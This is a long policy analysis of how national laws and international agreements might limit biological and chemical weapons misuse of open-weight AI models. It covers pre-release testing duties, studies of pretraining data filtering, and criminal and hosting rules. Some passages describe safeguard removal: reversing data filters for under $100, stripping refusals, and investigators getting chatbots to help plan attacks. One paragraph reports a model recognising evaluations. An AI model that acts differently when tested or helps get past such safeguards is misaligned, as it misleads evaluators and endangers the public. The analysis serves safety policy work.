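China requires a security assessment and a filing with regulators before a company launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The tests mostly concern illegal content, and the rules exclude developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, so they probably wouldn't apply to a company that only uploaded weights to a foreign hosting site. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses misuse for weapons and the risks of open models, but it is voluntary.

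The US federal government does not formally require anyone to submit a model for review. President Trump ordered a review scheme in June 2026, but it is voluntary and requires no licence or advance clearance. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it his administration's most significant step toward federal oversight. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had a review period of 90 days instead of 30. Federal agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. CAISI separately has voluntary agreements with developers to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describe these agreements as a possible basis for the new scheme.

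The line between voluntary and compulsory testing is less clear in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the White House's testing framework a de facto licensing system in mid-October, when the framework was still unpublished. Companies that depend on federal contracts and goodwill may feel unable to refuse testing. But informal pressure is not a legal duty, and the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* concludes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for pre-release review, outside audits or orders to stop a release.

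### Three strengths of duty

Laws that require testing can differ in what a developer has to do after a bad result.

| Duty | Closed model with a bad result | Open-weight model with a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Test and report | Developer discloses the result and may release | The same |
| Test and mitigate | Developer adds filters, customer checks and monitoring | Developer needs safeguards that still work after release |
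| Test and withhold | Developer keeps the model private or limits access | Developer may not publish the weights |

A duty to test models and withhold those that score above a threshold is a restriction on releasing weights. If a regulator must approve the results first, the duty is a licensing requirement. If the developer only has to wait for the regulator to finish its review, the duty delays release. Even a compulsory version of the American 30-day review would therefore be a restriction, though a mild one.

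Much would depend on whether the law made developers prove that a model is safe or regulators prove that it is dangerous. Tests cannot show that a model is safe, so the first rule could stop almost every capable open release. The second would stop far fewer, and perhaps only after long arguments about the evidence.

A duty to test and mitigate is a compromise for closed models, but it can be stricter for open weights. If the law requires the developer to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and no lasting safeguard can do that, the developer must withhold the model. A treaty that used the word "mitigate" would need to specify whether reasonable effort was enough.

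Supporters of withholding can fairly reply that, of the three, only withholding prevents the release of a model known to be dangerous. Reporting still warns governments to tighten DNA screening and other defences, lets hosting sites refuse the model, and exposes a company to embarrassment or legal trouble if it lied. Attackers could also use the report to choose which model to download. The developer should therefore send the full result to the regulator in confidence, ideally some weeks before release, with a less specific summary for the public. To keep that notice from becoming a delay, the law would have to let the developer release the model on the planned date whatever the regulator thought.

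### Filtering the training data

Safeguards on an open-weight model have to survive retraining, so the most promising method is to filter hazardous material out of the original training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Software first searched each document for suspicious terms. In the more selective version, a small AI model then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The stricter version skipped this review and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power.

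The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, far more than safeguards added after training can withstand. But they could still use hazardous information supplied with the question. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, and less well when a model can search the web.

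Ten thousand steps are also inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in the O'Brien study would cost under $100 in computing time. This assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset and the skill to use it, which may be harder to get than the money.

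Maiwald and colleagues studied the same safeguard in biological design tools. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others, and the difference grew with model size. Most of the effect came from one family of viruses. Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had also found that attackers may be able to recover capabilities that developers tried to filter out.

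Later work may make filtering last longer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with periodic training that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, using medical writing as a harmless stand-in. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to match the performance of an unfiltered model. That is a large improvement, but 20 times $100 is still only $2,000, and a result from a small model and medical text may not carry over to a large model and weapons.

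OpenAI's data filtering for gpt-oss had disappointing results partly because it was mild. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half, which is much less than removing a subject altogether. The retrained model then did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without the cuts. A law that required only "data filtering" would treat OpenAI's approach and O'Brien's as equal. It should instead require developers to report what they removed and how much retraining it takes to restore the capability. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering but none gave precise details.

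Strict filtering also makes open models less useful to honest users, such as virologists doing vaccine research, who need some of the knowledge it removes. Developers could publish the filtered model and offer the unfiltered one to vetted researchers, but they would then have to protect the unfiltered weights from theft.

### Vague thresholds and models that recognise tests

A threshold such as "meaningful help to novices" lets a company decide what counts as meaningful after seeing the results, and commercial pressure gives it a reason to interpret them generously. A better duty would require the developer to send a regulator its tests, comparison group and passing scores before testing began, and to explain any later change. Most of this could be public, because a passing score doesn't reveal how to make a weapon. Tests also become too easy as models improve, so the regulator would need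 to replace them regularly and keep some secret.

Tests are less reliable if a model can recognise them. Anzen Research, a small independent auditor, reports that Kimi K3 almost always recognised when it was being evaluated. The audit is limited, though its logs are public, and recognising a test is different from deliberately doing badly on it. But developers would still underestimate the danger if a model behaved more cautiously during tests.

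Worst-case fine-tuning should help testers find abilities that a model might not otherwise show, though it may not work on every model. The training rewards correct and complete answers, which pushes the model to use those abilities. If its score jumps after a little training, that suggests the first test missed something.

### Small developers and modified models

OpenAI had its own training system, specialist data and staff who knew how to retrain a model safely, all of which a university laboratory lacks. If everyone who publishes a model had to repeat what OpenAI did, large companies could comply, but many academic groups would have to stop publishing. The state laws avoid this by applying their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU avoids it mainly by basing its duties on how much computing power was used to train the model.

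Both approaches miss models that matter. Even if every chip used to train gpt-oss-120b had run without pause at its full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would have been 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and far below California's threshold. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold.

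A duty could instead start with a cheap screening test for any model whose developer trained it on sensitive biological or chemical data, and require the full procedure only after a high score. A public institute could run the expensive part for developers that can't afford it, and would be a safer place to keep retrained models than hundreds of separate laboratories. The institute would need enough staff to work quickly, or small developers would face the delay that the duty was supposed to avoid.

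A testing duty is hardest to apply to modified models. METR notes that its review of gpt-oss did not consider the possibility that a biology company would retrain the model extensively for ordinary research and then publish the result for others to build on. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Undoing a data filter can cost under $100, so the changes most relevant to weapons could fall far below that threshold.

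Lawmakers could require a new test whenever someone publishes a version of a model with substantially more training in biology or chemistry, however little computing power that training took. Companies, universities and hosting sites could follow such a rule. A person who retrained a model at home and shared it anonymously would probably ignore it, and the original developer would have no way of knowing.

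## Can the law govern what people do with a model and leave the model itself alone?

The law can mostly govern what people do with a model and leave the model itself alone. Under American and British law, making a biological or chemical weapon with a model's help is the same crime as making one from a textbook, and a developer who published the model in good faith is not guilty of a crime. Existing law is weaker against people who are still planning and have obtained no materials, and against those who share or host models adapted for weapons work. New rules on conduct could cover most of these cases without restricting ordinary open release, but the police would still have to find out about them in time.

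This approach suits governments that prefer not to regulate models directly. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, the British minister Kanishka Narayan said the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use".

### The treaty duties and three countries' laws

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention criminal penalties, but Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires them. Parties to the chemical convention must also apply their criminal laws to their own nationals abroad and give one another legal assistance.

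The American statute on biological weapons, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. The same penalty applies to attempts, threats and conspiracies, and to knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation do so. It does not mention helping a lone individual, but the general federal law on aiding and abetting covers that. The chemical statute, in govinfo's *Chapter 11B—Chemical Weapons*, is broader and punishes anyone who knowingly assists another person "in any way".

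The chemical statute can also apply earlier in a plot. Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 229F (Definitions)* counts a precursor as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A plotter who buys one ordinary ingredient to make a weapon has therefore already committed the full offence.

Another American law forbids teaching people to make or use weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to do so, if the person intends the information to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts that Congress passed the law after bomb recipes spread online following the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Weights adapted to produce instructions for weapons of mass destruction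 might well count as "information".

Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* also carries a life sentence. It covers people who transfer an agent when they know, or have reason to believe, that someone is likely to use it for a non-peaceful purpose. British chemical weapons law bans developing, producing, possessing and using the weapons, taking part in their transfer, and making military preparations to use them. The Government of Montserrat's *The Chemical Weapons OT Order 2005* extends that law to the overseas territories.

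British terrorism law applies earlier still. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of that law, concludes that anyone who uses a model intending to commit a terrorist act is already guilty of preparing for terrorism. A separate offence covers possessing information designed to be of practical help to terrorists, and Hall sees no reason why a specially adapted model should not count. He thinks possession would be hard to prove when the model runs on somebody else's server. It should be easier to prove with a downloaded open-weight model, because the file is on the suspect's own computer.

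China's Criminal Law punishes people who endanger public safety by illegally making, trading, transporting or storing toxic substances or infectious pathogens. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, bans developing, making, acquiring or using biological weapons. Chinese law also punishes preparation for crimes in general, which it defines as preparing tools or creating the conditions for a crime, though courts can reduce or waive the penalty. Amendments in 2015 added offences of preparing for terrorism and of knowingly providing technical support, such as server hosting, for online crimes.

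### Which uses of AI are already crimes

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of crimes committed through AI agents, calls a criminal user's liability straightforward. A person who commits the act with the required intent is liable, even if they had to trick the model into helping. Liability is more complicated if an agent goes beyond what the user intended and causes a bigger or unrelated crime.

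| What the person does | American law | British law |
|---|---|---|
| Makes or keeps a weapon with a model's help | A crime | A crime |
| Plans an attack with a model but has obtained no materials | A crime if it amounts to an attempt or conspiracy | A crime if the purpose is terrorist |
| Adapts a model for someone they know to be planning an attack | Probably a crime | Probably a crime |
| Publishes a model adapted for weapons work without caring who uses it | Probably not a crime | Probably a crime under terrorism law |
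| Publishes an ordinary open-weight model | Not a crime | Not a crime |

Police and prosecutors often rely on conspiracy charges to stop a plot early, because the crime is the agreement itself. But an agreement takes at least two people, and Hall points out that a person cannot conspire with a chatbot. If a model replaces a human accomplice, prosecutors can't charge conspiracy, and the police lose someone who might have informed on the plotter.

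### Where the existing law falls short

A lone plotter who has obtained no materials can be hard to charge. In English law, an attempt must be more than merely preparatory, so months of planning with a model may not qualify. The terrorism offence covers earlier preparation, but BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier* explains that prosecutors must also link the preparation to an ideological cause, which someone who wants to kill strangers out of a personal grievance may not have. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (Hall, 2025) advised against widening the definition of terrorism and suggested a new offence for planning other mass-casualty attacks. The UK government has since promised legislation to close what it calls "a clear gap". Such an offence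 would cover attacks of any kind, including biological and chemical ones.

Reckless distribution is harder to prosecute. Suppose someone trains an open-weight model on hazardous material, posts it under a false name and doesn't care what happens next. The American law on instructions requires intent or knowledge of a recipient's plans, and this person has neither. British terrorism law might cover the case, but the biological weapons statutes of both countries apply to agents, toxins and equipment, not model weights.

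Companies that host such a model, rent out computers to run it or fine-tune it for a customer can also escape liability if they don't know what it is for. The weapons statutes don't require them to find out. Hall doubts that even a model's creator has a common-law duty in Britain to prevent misuse.

### Three possible rules

Three new duties could fill these gaps. The offence of planning a mass-casualty attack would complement them, but it has little to do with AI and governments can adopt it separately.

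| Rule in plain words | Who must obey | Required mental state | Exemption for defensive research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not adapt a model to help people make biological or chemical weapons, and do not supply a model so adapted | Every person and company | Intent when adapting it. Knowledge of the adaptation, or of the recipient's plans, when supplying it | Tests and defensive work that keep the adapted weights secure |
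| Once notified of such a model, block access to it and preserve the evidence | Hosting sites, cloud providers and fine-tuning services | Knowledge, including knowledge gained from an official notice | Secure copies that the authority has approved for testing |
| Report serious incidents of weapons misuse to the national authority | The same companies, and those that offer models as a service | Knowledge of facts that make the threat credible | Tests registered in advance, and ordinary scientific questions |

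### A ban on adapting or supplying models for weapons

Britain has already written an offence of this kind for a different harm. In 2025 a minister told Parliament that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal, but the fine-tuned models used to make them were not (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply such an image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but this offence was not yet in force in July. Another section takes a similar approach to tools that make fake intimate images. Neither offence restricts general-purpose image models.

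A weapons offence would be harder to define than one covering image generators. An illegal image shows what its generator can do, but a model's answer about a pathogen may be equally useful to an attacker and a vaccine researcher. Courts would have to apply the conventions' general-purpose criterion to software, looking for evidence of purpose in the training examples, the developer's messages and the model's advertising.

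The wording on intent also needs care. Hall warns that the creator of a popular general model may be virtually certain that somebody will misuse it, and English courts can treat virtual certainty as intent. Suppose one downloader in a million wants to build a weapon. If 3 million different people download a model, the chance that at least one of them has this aim is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 95%

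A law against supplying a model "knowing that someone will misuse it" could therefore make almost every popular release a crime. The rule should apply only if the defendant knew that the model had been specially adapted for weapons work or knew about a particular recipient's plans, because most of the protection for open release depends on this limit.

Legislators could add a lesser offence of reckless supply. Ireland has a precedent for biological agents in the Law Reform Commission's *Biological Weapons Act 2011* (2011), which covers people who transfer an agent while reckless about whether someone intends it for a hostile purpose. For models, the prosecution should have to prove that the supplier knew about the special adaptation and consciously ignored a serious risk. Removing a model's refusals should not be enough by itself. Many people do this for reasons unrelated to weapons, and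 Hall considers it too remote from terrorism unless its purpose was to enable terrorist content.

### A duty on hosts to act on notice

The British image law does not require hosting companies to search everything that users upload. A host commits no offence if it didn't know what a file was and promptly removes it after finding out. A weapons rule could work the same way but set a deadline. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that companies must remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of notification. A model adapted for weapons work would justify a shorter deadline, perhaps 24 hours.

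Only a notice from the national authority should trigger automatic removal. If anyone could demand it, companies could use complaints to get rivals' models taken down. A complaint from anyone else could require the host to review the model and pass on credible cases. The uploader should be able to appeal, but the model would stay offline during the appeal.

The authority's power must also have clear limits. If officials could order hosts to remove any model they considered too capable, the duty would in effect become a restriction on model weights. A notice should therefore have to identify evidence that the model was adapted for weapons work, and a court should be able to review the notice.

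Removing a model from a hosting site mainly stops casual users. Cloud providers and fine-tuning services can do more, because they can stop a running job and preserve the customer's payment records and training files. They could do this without inspecting every customer's work, but some misuse would then go unnoticed until someone else reported it.

### A duty to report serious incidents

New York's new law and the EU's AI Act already require large developers to report certain serious incidents. A weapons rule would cover more companies but fewer events. Companies might have to report, for example, a user who appears to be planning to make a weapon, the theft of weights produced in a worst-case fine-tuning test, or the discovery of a model adapted for weapons work. They could have 24 hours to report an apparent danger to life and 72 hours for anything else.

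Voluntary reporting has already led to criminal charges. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* reported that Anthropic had told the police about alleged threats of a mass shooting in a Claude chat. The case didn't involve biology or chemistry, and a charge doesn't prove guilt, but it shows that a report can reach the police before an attack. Companies don't always report such users, however. Maariv's *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט* described people who asked chatbots how to prepare poisons and biological weapons. The companies blocked their accounts, but the authorities never heard about them.

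Companies can report only what they notice. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. Even the largest companies' monitoring of their hosted models is therefore far from complete.

The publisher of an open-weight model should have to report a dangerous adapted version if it learns of one, but it can't report users' private conversations because it doesn't have them. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, British ministers have a new power to extend online safety rules to AI services that people use to commit or facilitate certain serious offences, with penalties of up to 10% of global revenue. That power doesn't cover a model on a home computer,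 because it is not an online service.

Reporting could also push careful attackers from hosted models to private ones. Impulsive or inexperienced people are more likely to keep using the hosted service and be detected. Detecting them is still useful because they may need a model's help most, but the number of reports would be a poor guide to how many skilled attackers remained undetected.

### Detection, attribution and deterrence

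In a simple model of deterrence, a person gives up on a crime if

*p* × *S* > *B*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *S* is how much the punishment matters to that person and *B* is what they expect to gain. Running a model privately reduces *p*. If the attacker expects to die, *S* may be close to zero. Longer sentences would then make little difference.

The people who supply attackers with models are easier to deter than the attackers themselves. Someone who adapts models for money or attention probably wants to stay out of prison, and a hosting company has staff, assets and a reputation to lose. Even a modest chance of prosecution could outweigh what they gain. The new offences would therefore probably help most against attackers who depend on suppliers because they lack the skill to adapt a model themselves.

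However, suppliers can hide. Investigators may be able to trace an adapted model to the published original, but this does not identify the person who altered it. Hall also notes that many of the people who make and distribute AI are overseas, beyond the reach of British police. Prosecutors can still bring a case against an attacker whom the police have found, because a court does not need to know which model the advice came from if the defendant had a weapon and intended to use it.

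Criminal law can also prevent attacks even when it doesn't deter them, because it lets the police intervene early. Under the Biological Weapons Act, a British court can issue a search warrant if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is about to commit an offence. Officers can then seize documents, equipment and substances. If the suspect ran a model privately, any conversations and training files saved on their computer may be good evidence of intent.

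Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the planning, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*. Few details are public, so it is unclear whether his use of AI helped the police find him. Police can learn of a plot from family members, informants, suppliers or online posts without access to the model. If someone works alone and says nothing, the first warning may come from an order for materials.

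Cooperation would be easier if countries defined the offence similarly. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so someone who publishes a weapons-adapted model from a country without such an offence may be safe there. Countries could also apply the offence to their own nationals abroad, as the American and British biological weapons laws do. Cooperation would still depend on politics. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, but they have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal matters since 2000, so exchanging evidence and prosecuting suspects at home would be more realistic than extradition.

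### Vague offences and the risk to research

A broad offence could discourage useful work even if prosecutors rarely used it. Hall identifies two likely ways for a new law on AI and terrorism to fail: the authorities can't enforce it, or it scares off researchers and investors. The rules above carry both risks. A biologist who fine-tunes a model on pathogen data for vaccine research may fear that a prosecutor will treat this as adapting the model for weapons work. Students may stop asking ordinary questions about disease if they think a company will report them.

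Free speech is a further constraint in the United States. The American law on instructions took three Congresses to pass, partly because of the First Amendment. Under a 1969 Supreme Court decision, the government can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Congressional Research Service found that later decisions seemed to allow more flexibility to punish someone who teaches particular people to commit a specific offence. Counsel Stack's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment* describes a case in which a federal court refused to dismiss charges under the law on instructions against a man accused of demonstrating how to make a destructive device. The decision did not settle how the law applies to AI. A ban on knowingly helping a plotter would probably be safer in American courts than one on reckless publication,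 because it is closer to the existing law.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court also limited a broadly written weapons statute, refusing to apply the chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's property. The decision protects people from absurd prosecutions, but a researcher planning a project can't rely on what a court might decide years later.

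Clear exemptions would help more. The American biological weapons law protects "bona fide research", which is flexible but may require a scientist to argue after an arrest that their work qualifies. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that under Britain's image law, ministers can instead permit organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing. Permission gives organisations certainty in advance, but a system based only on permission would favour large companies and institutes with good government contacts.

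A weapons law could guarantee protection to developers and evaluators who register a worst-case fine-tuning test and keep the resulting weights secure, while still letting everyone else rely on a general exemption for peaceful research. The prosecution should have to prove knowledge or intent, whereas the British image law partly requires the defendant to disprove it. Prosecutions could also require approval from a senior law officer, as they already do under the Biological Weapons Act in England and Wales.

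The duty to report an incident should depend on evidence of a plan, such as a stated wish to hurt people or an attempt to obtain materials under a false identity. An interest in dangerous pathogens should not be enough. Otherwise, companies will report thousands of scientists and students to protect themselves, and the police will have less time for the few people who are planning an attack.

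## Which of these duties might the permanent members accept, and in what legal form?

The five permanent members are most likely to accept DNA screening and criminal laws against weapons misuse, partly because neither has to mention AI. It would be harder for them to agree on testing models before release, although the United States wants to discuss such checks with China. For any of these duties, national laws that companies must obey to sell in a large market will probably come before a new Security Council resolution.

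### Applying the five tests

A duty acceptable to the permanent members would permit the release of open-weight models, burden rivals about equally, leave enforcement to each state, let others check compliance without seeing secrets, and have domestic precedents.

| Duty | Permits release? | Similar cost to rivals? | Enforced at home? | Checkable without secrets? | Domestic precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
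| Screen DNA orders | Yes | Mostly, though American firms sell most screening services | Yes | Yes, with test orders | Partial: a US funding condition and an EU proposal |
| Check chemical customers | Yes | Mostly, since both countries have large chemical industries | Yes | Partly, because sellers' records are private | Yes: laws on drug and explosives precursors |
| Test models and report | Yes | Doubtful, because open models need extra tests | Yes | Partly, because outsiders can retest only published weights | Partial: EU and US state laws |
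| Test models and withhold dangerous ones | No | No, because China relies more on open release | Yes | Partly, because the parties must agree on what is dangerous | Weak outside the EU |
| Punish weapons misuse, including the supply of adapted models | Yes, if the offence requires knowledge or intent | Yes | Yes | Partly, because laws are public but investigations are not | Strong for weapons, weak for adapted models |
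| Make hosts remove adapted models and report incidents | Yes, if officials need evidence of adaptation | Mostly, since both countries have large hosting sites | Yes | Partly | Partial: rules on illegal images and AI incidents |

Of these duties, DNA screening has the best chance of acceptance, and it has support among scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, backed it in an April 2026 statement. In 2021, researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped write a code of conduct for biologists, which China then promoted to other members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Scientists can't commit their governments, but a Chinese ministry that wanted to draft a screening law would find willing experts in China.

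If the testing duty required worst-case fine-tuning only for open models, Chinese companies would do most of the extra work. Lawmakers could even this out by requiring the same test of the most capable closed models. That test would also show how dangerous closed weights could become if someone stole and retrained them.

The closest precedent between the United States and China for controlling chemicals concerns fentanyl. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Washington had welcomed Chinese export controls on two more chemicals used to make the drug. China enforces these controls itself, and the United States has a strong interest in the result. A similar arrangement could cover chemical weapons precursors, although both governments would find it harder to tell whether it worked, because chemical attacks are much rarer than fentanyl deaths.

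### What Trump and Xi have agreed about AI

The United States and China came close to a shared aim at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-State actors from getting hold of AI models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that China's foreign ministry confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue". Both governments accepted the aim of keeping biological and chemical weapons from non-State actors when they voted for Resolution 1540. But Bessent's wording suits closed models better than open ones, because anyone can download an open model. A protocol that followed his words literally would have to restrict access to model weights.

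In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent also spoke of settling on US best practices and values and then taking them to the rest of the world. Chinese officials are more likely to accept a standard they helped write.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The two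 governments' official wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is otherwise almost identical. Both promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentioned weapons in that passage.

The United States and China planned another round for November but described its purpose differently. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent expected to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested starting with a common definition of a major risk. It also proposed rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

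Those rules would matter for biological and chemical weapons because a government that learned of a stolen, weapons-adapted model could warn the other through the channel before anyone used the model. But as EconoTimes pointed out, neither government has publicly explained what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Without an agreed threshold for reporting, each side could keep quiet about embarrassing cases and still claim to be complying.

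It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent said that work on it had begun, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (11 November 2026). The governments had announced no separate date by 17 November, and a week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. In that commentary, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Pre-release duties therefore have some support in both countries' public debate, but there is no public sign that the governments have agreed on any.

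Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Neither account describes a commitment on biological or chemical weapons. The two leaders are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

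Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen to issue a three-way declaration. In the text, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but do not mention AI, biology or chemistry. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. The three governments can evidently still agree on a non-proliferation text, though a vague one.

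### Should the talks leave open models alone?

MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States should not use these talks to press China to restrict open models. China would see safety as a pretext for holding back its AI industry. Pressing for restrictions would also contradict American policy, since the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models and cites their "geostrategic value". In their view, the two sides could still discuss how to make open models more secure, because neither has solved that problem.

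They oppose seeking a binding treaty and want the dialogue to be an exchange between technical experts, in which neither side makes its safety measures conditional on the other's. The exchange could cover tests of whether AI can help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They would follow the example of the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden each affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which both governments thought sensible anyway.

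Others have asked for more. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who favours agreements that would probably limit China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on subjects including biosecurity and use by non-state actors. A promise that each side can drop at any time does little to reassure the other. McGuire's approach would at least address that problem, but both governments have more reason to refuse limits on AI development than any other kind of commitment.

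The case against a binding agreement is much weaker for DNA suppliers than for AI developers. A screening duty does not disadvantage either country's AI companies, and its benefits grow when foreign suppliers also comply. The two governments could negotiate such a duty without negotiating open-source policy.

They would need to send the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that at a 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. An AI dialogue that grew out of trade talks could easily lack anyone who regulates laboratories.

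### Where each permanent member stands

The five governments disagree about whether the UN should deal with AI at all, and they have disagreed for much longer about how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Member | AI at the UN | Biological verification |
|---|---|---|
| China | Wants shared rules, with the UN in a central role | Supports a binding verification protocol |
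| France | Wants the Council to keep following AI's effects on security | Backed the protocol talks and later proposed that states review one another's implementation |
| Russia | Voted against two texts on military AI | Wants protocol talks to resume |
| United Kingdom | Convened the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023 | Backed the protocol talks and supports further work on compliance |
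| United States | Rejects global governance of AI and voted against the same two texts | Rejected the draft protocol in 2001 but proposed an AI-based verification system in 2025 |

The General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on both texts on 6 November 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the first passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting. The United States and Russia voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The second text, on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

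American diplomats said the first text risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over AI. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, so its position could change again under another president, but it looks firm for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States voted against a three-day meeting, so it is unlikely to support a binding Council resolution about AI models. Its votes on military AI are much weaker evidence of how it would treat a rule for DNA companies.

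France was the only permanent member among the four Security Council members that issued a statement on AI in December 2025. The others were Denmark, Greece and Slovenia. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, explains that the statement takes no position on AI governance because states disagree about whether the Council should have any role in it.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a verification protocol with declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors might expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories, and would probably miss a hidden programme because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons. China and Russia have since called for a binding protocol. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce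 the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Such a system could help sort published research and trade records, but it would not give anyone access to a closed laboratory.

Trust among the permanent members is also low. The US government has assessed that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. Russia has accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine, which the United States denies. In November 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its accusation. Only China voted with it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

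### How Resolution 1540 won every vote in 2004

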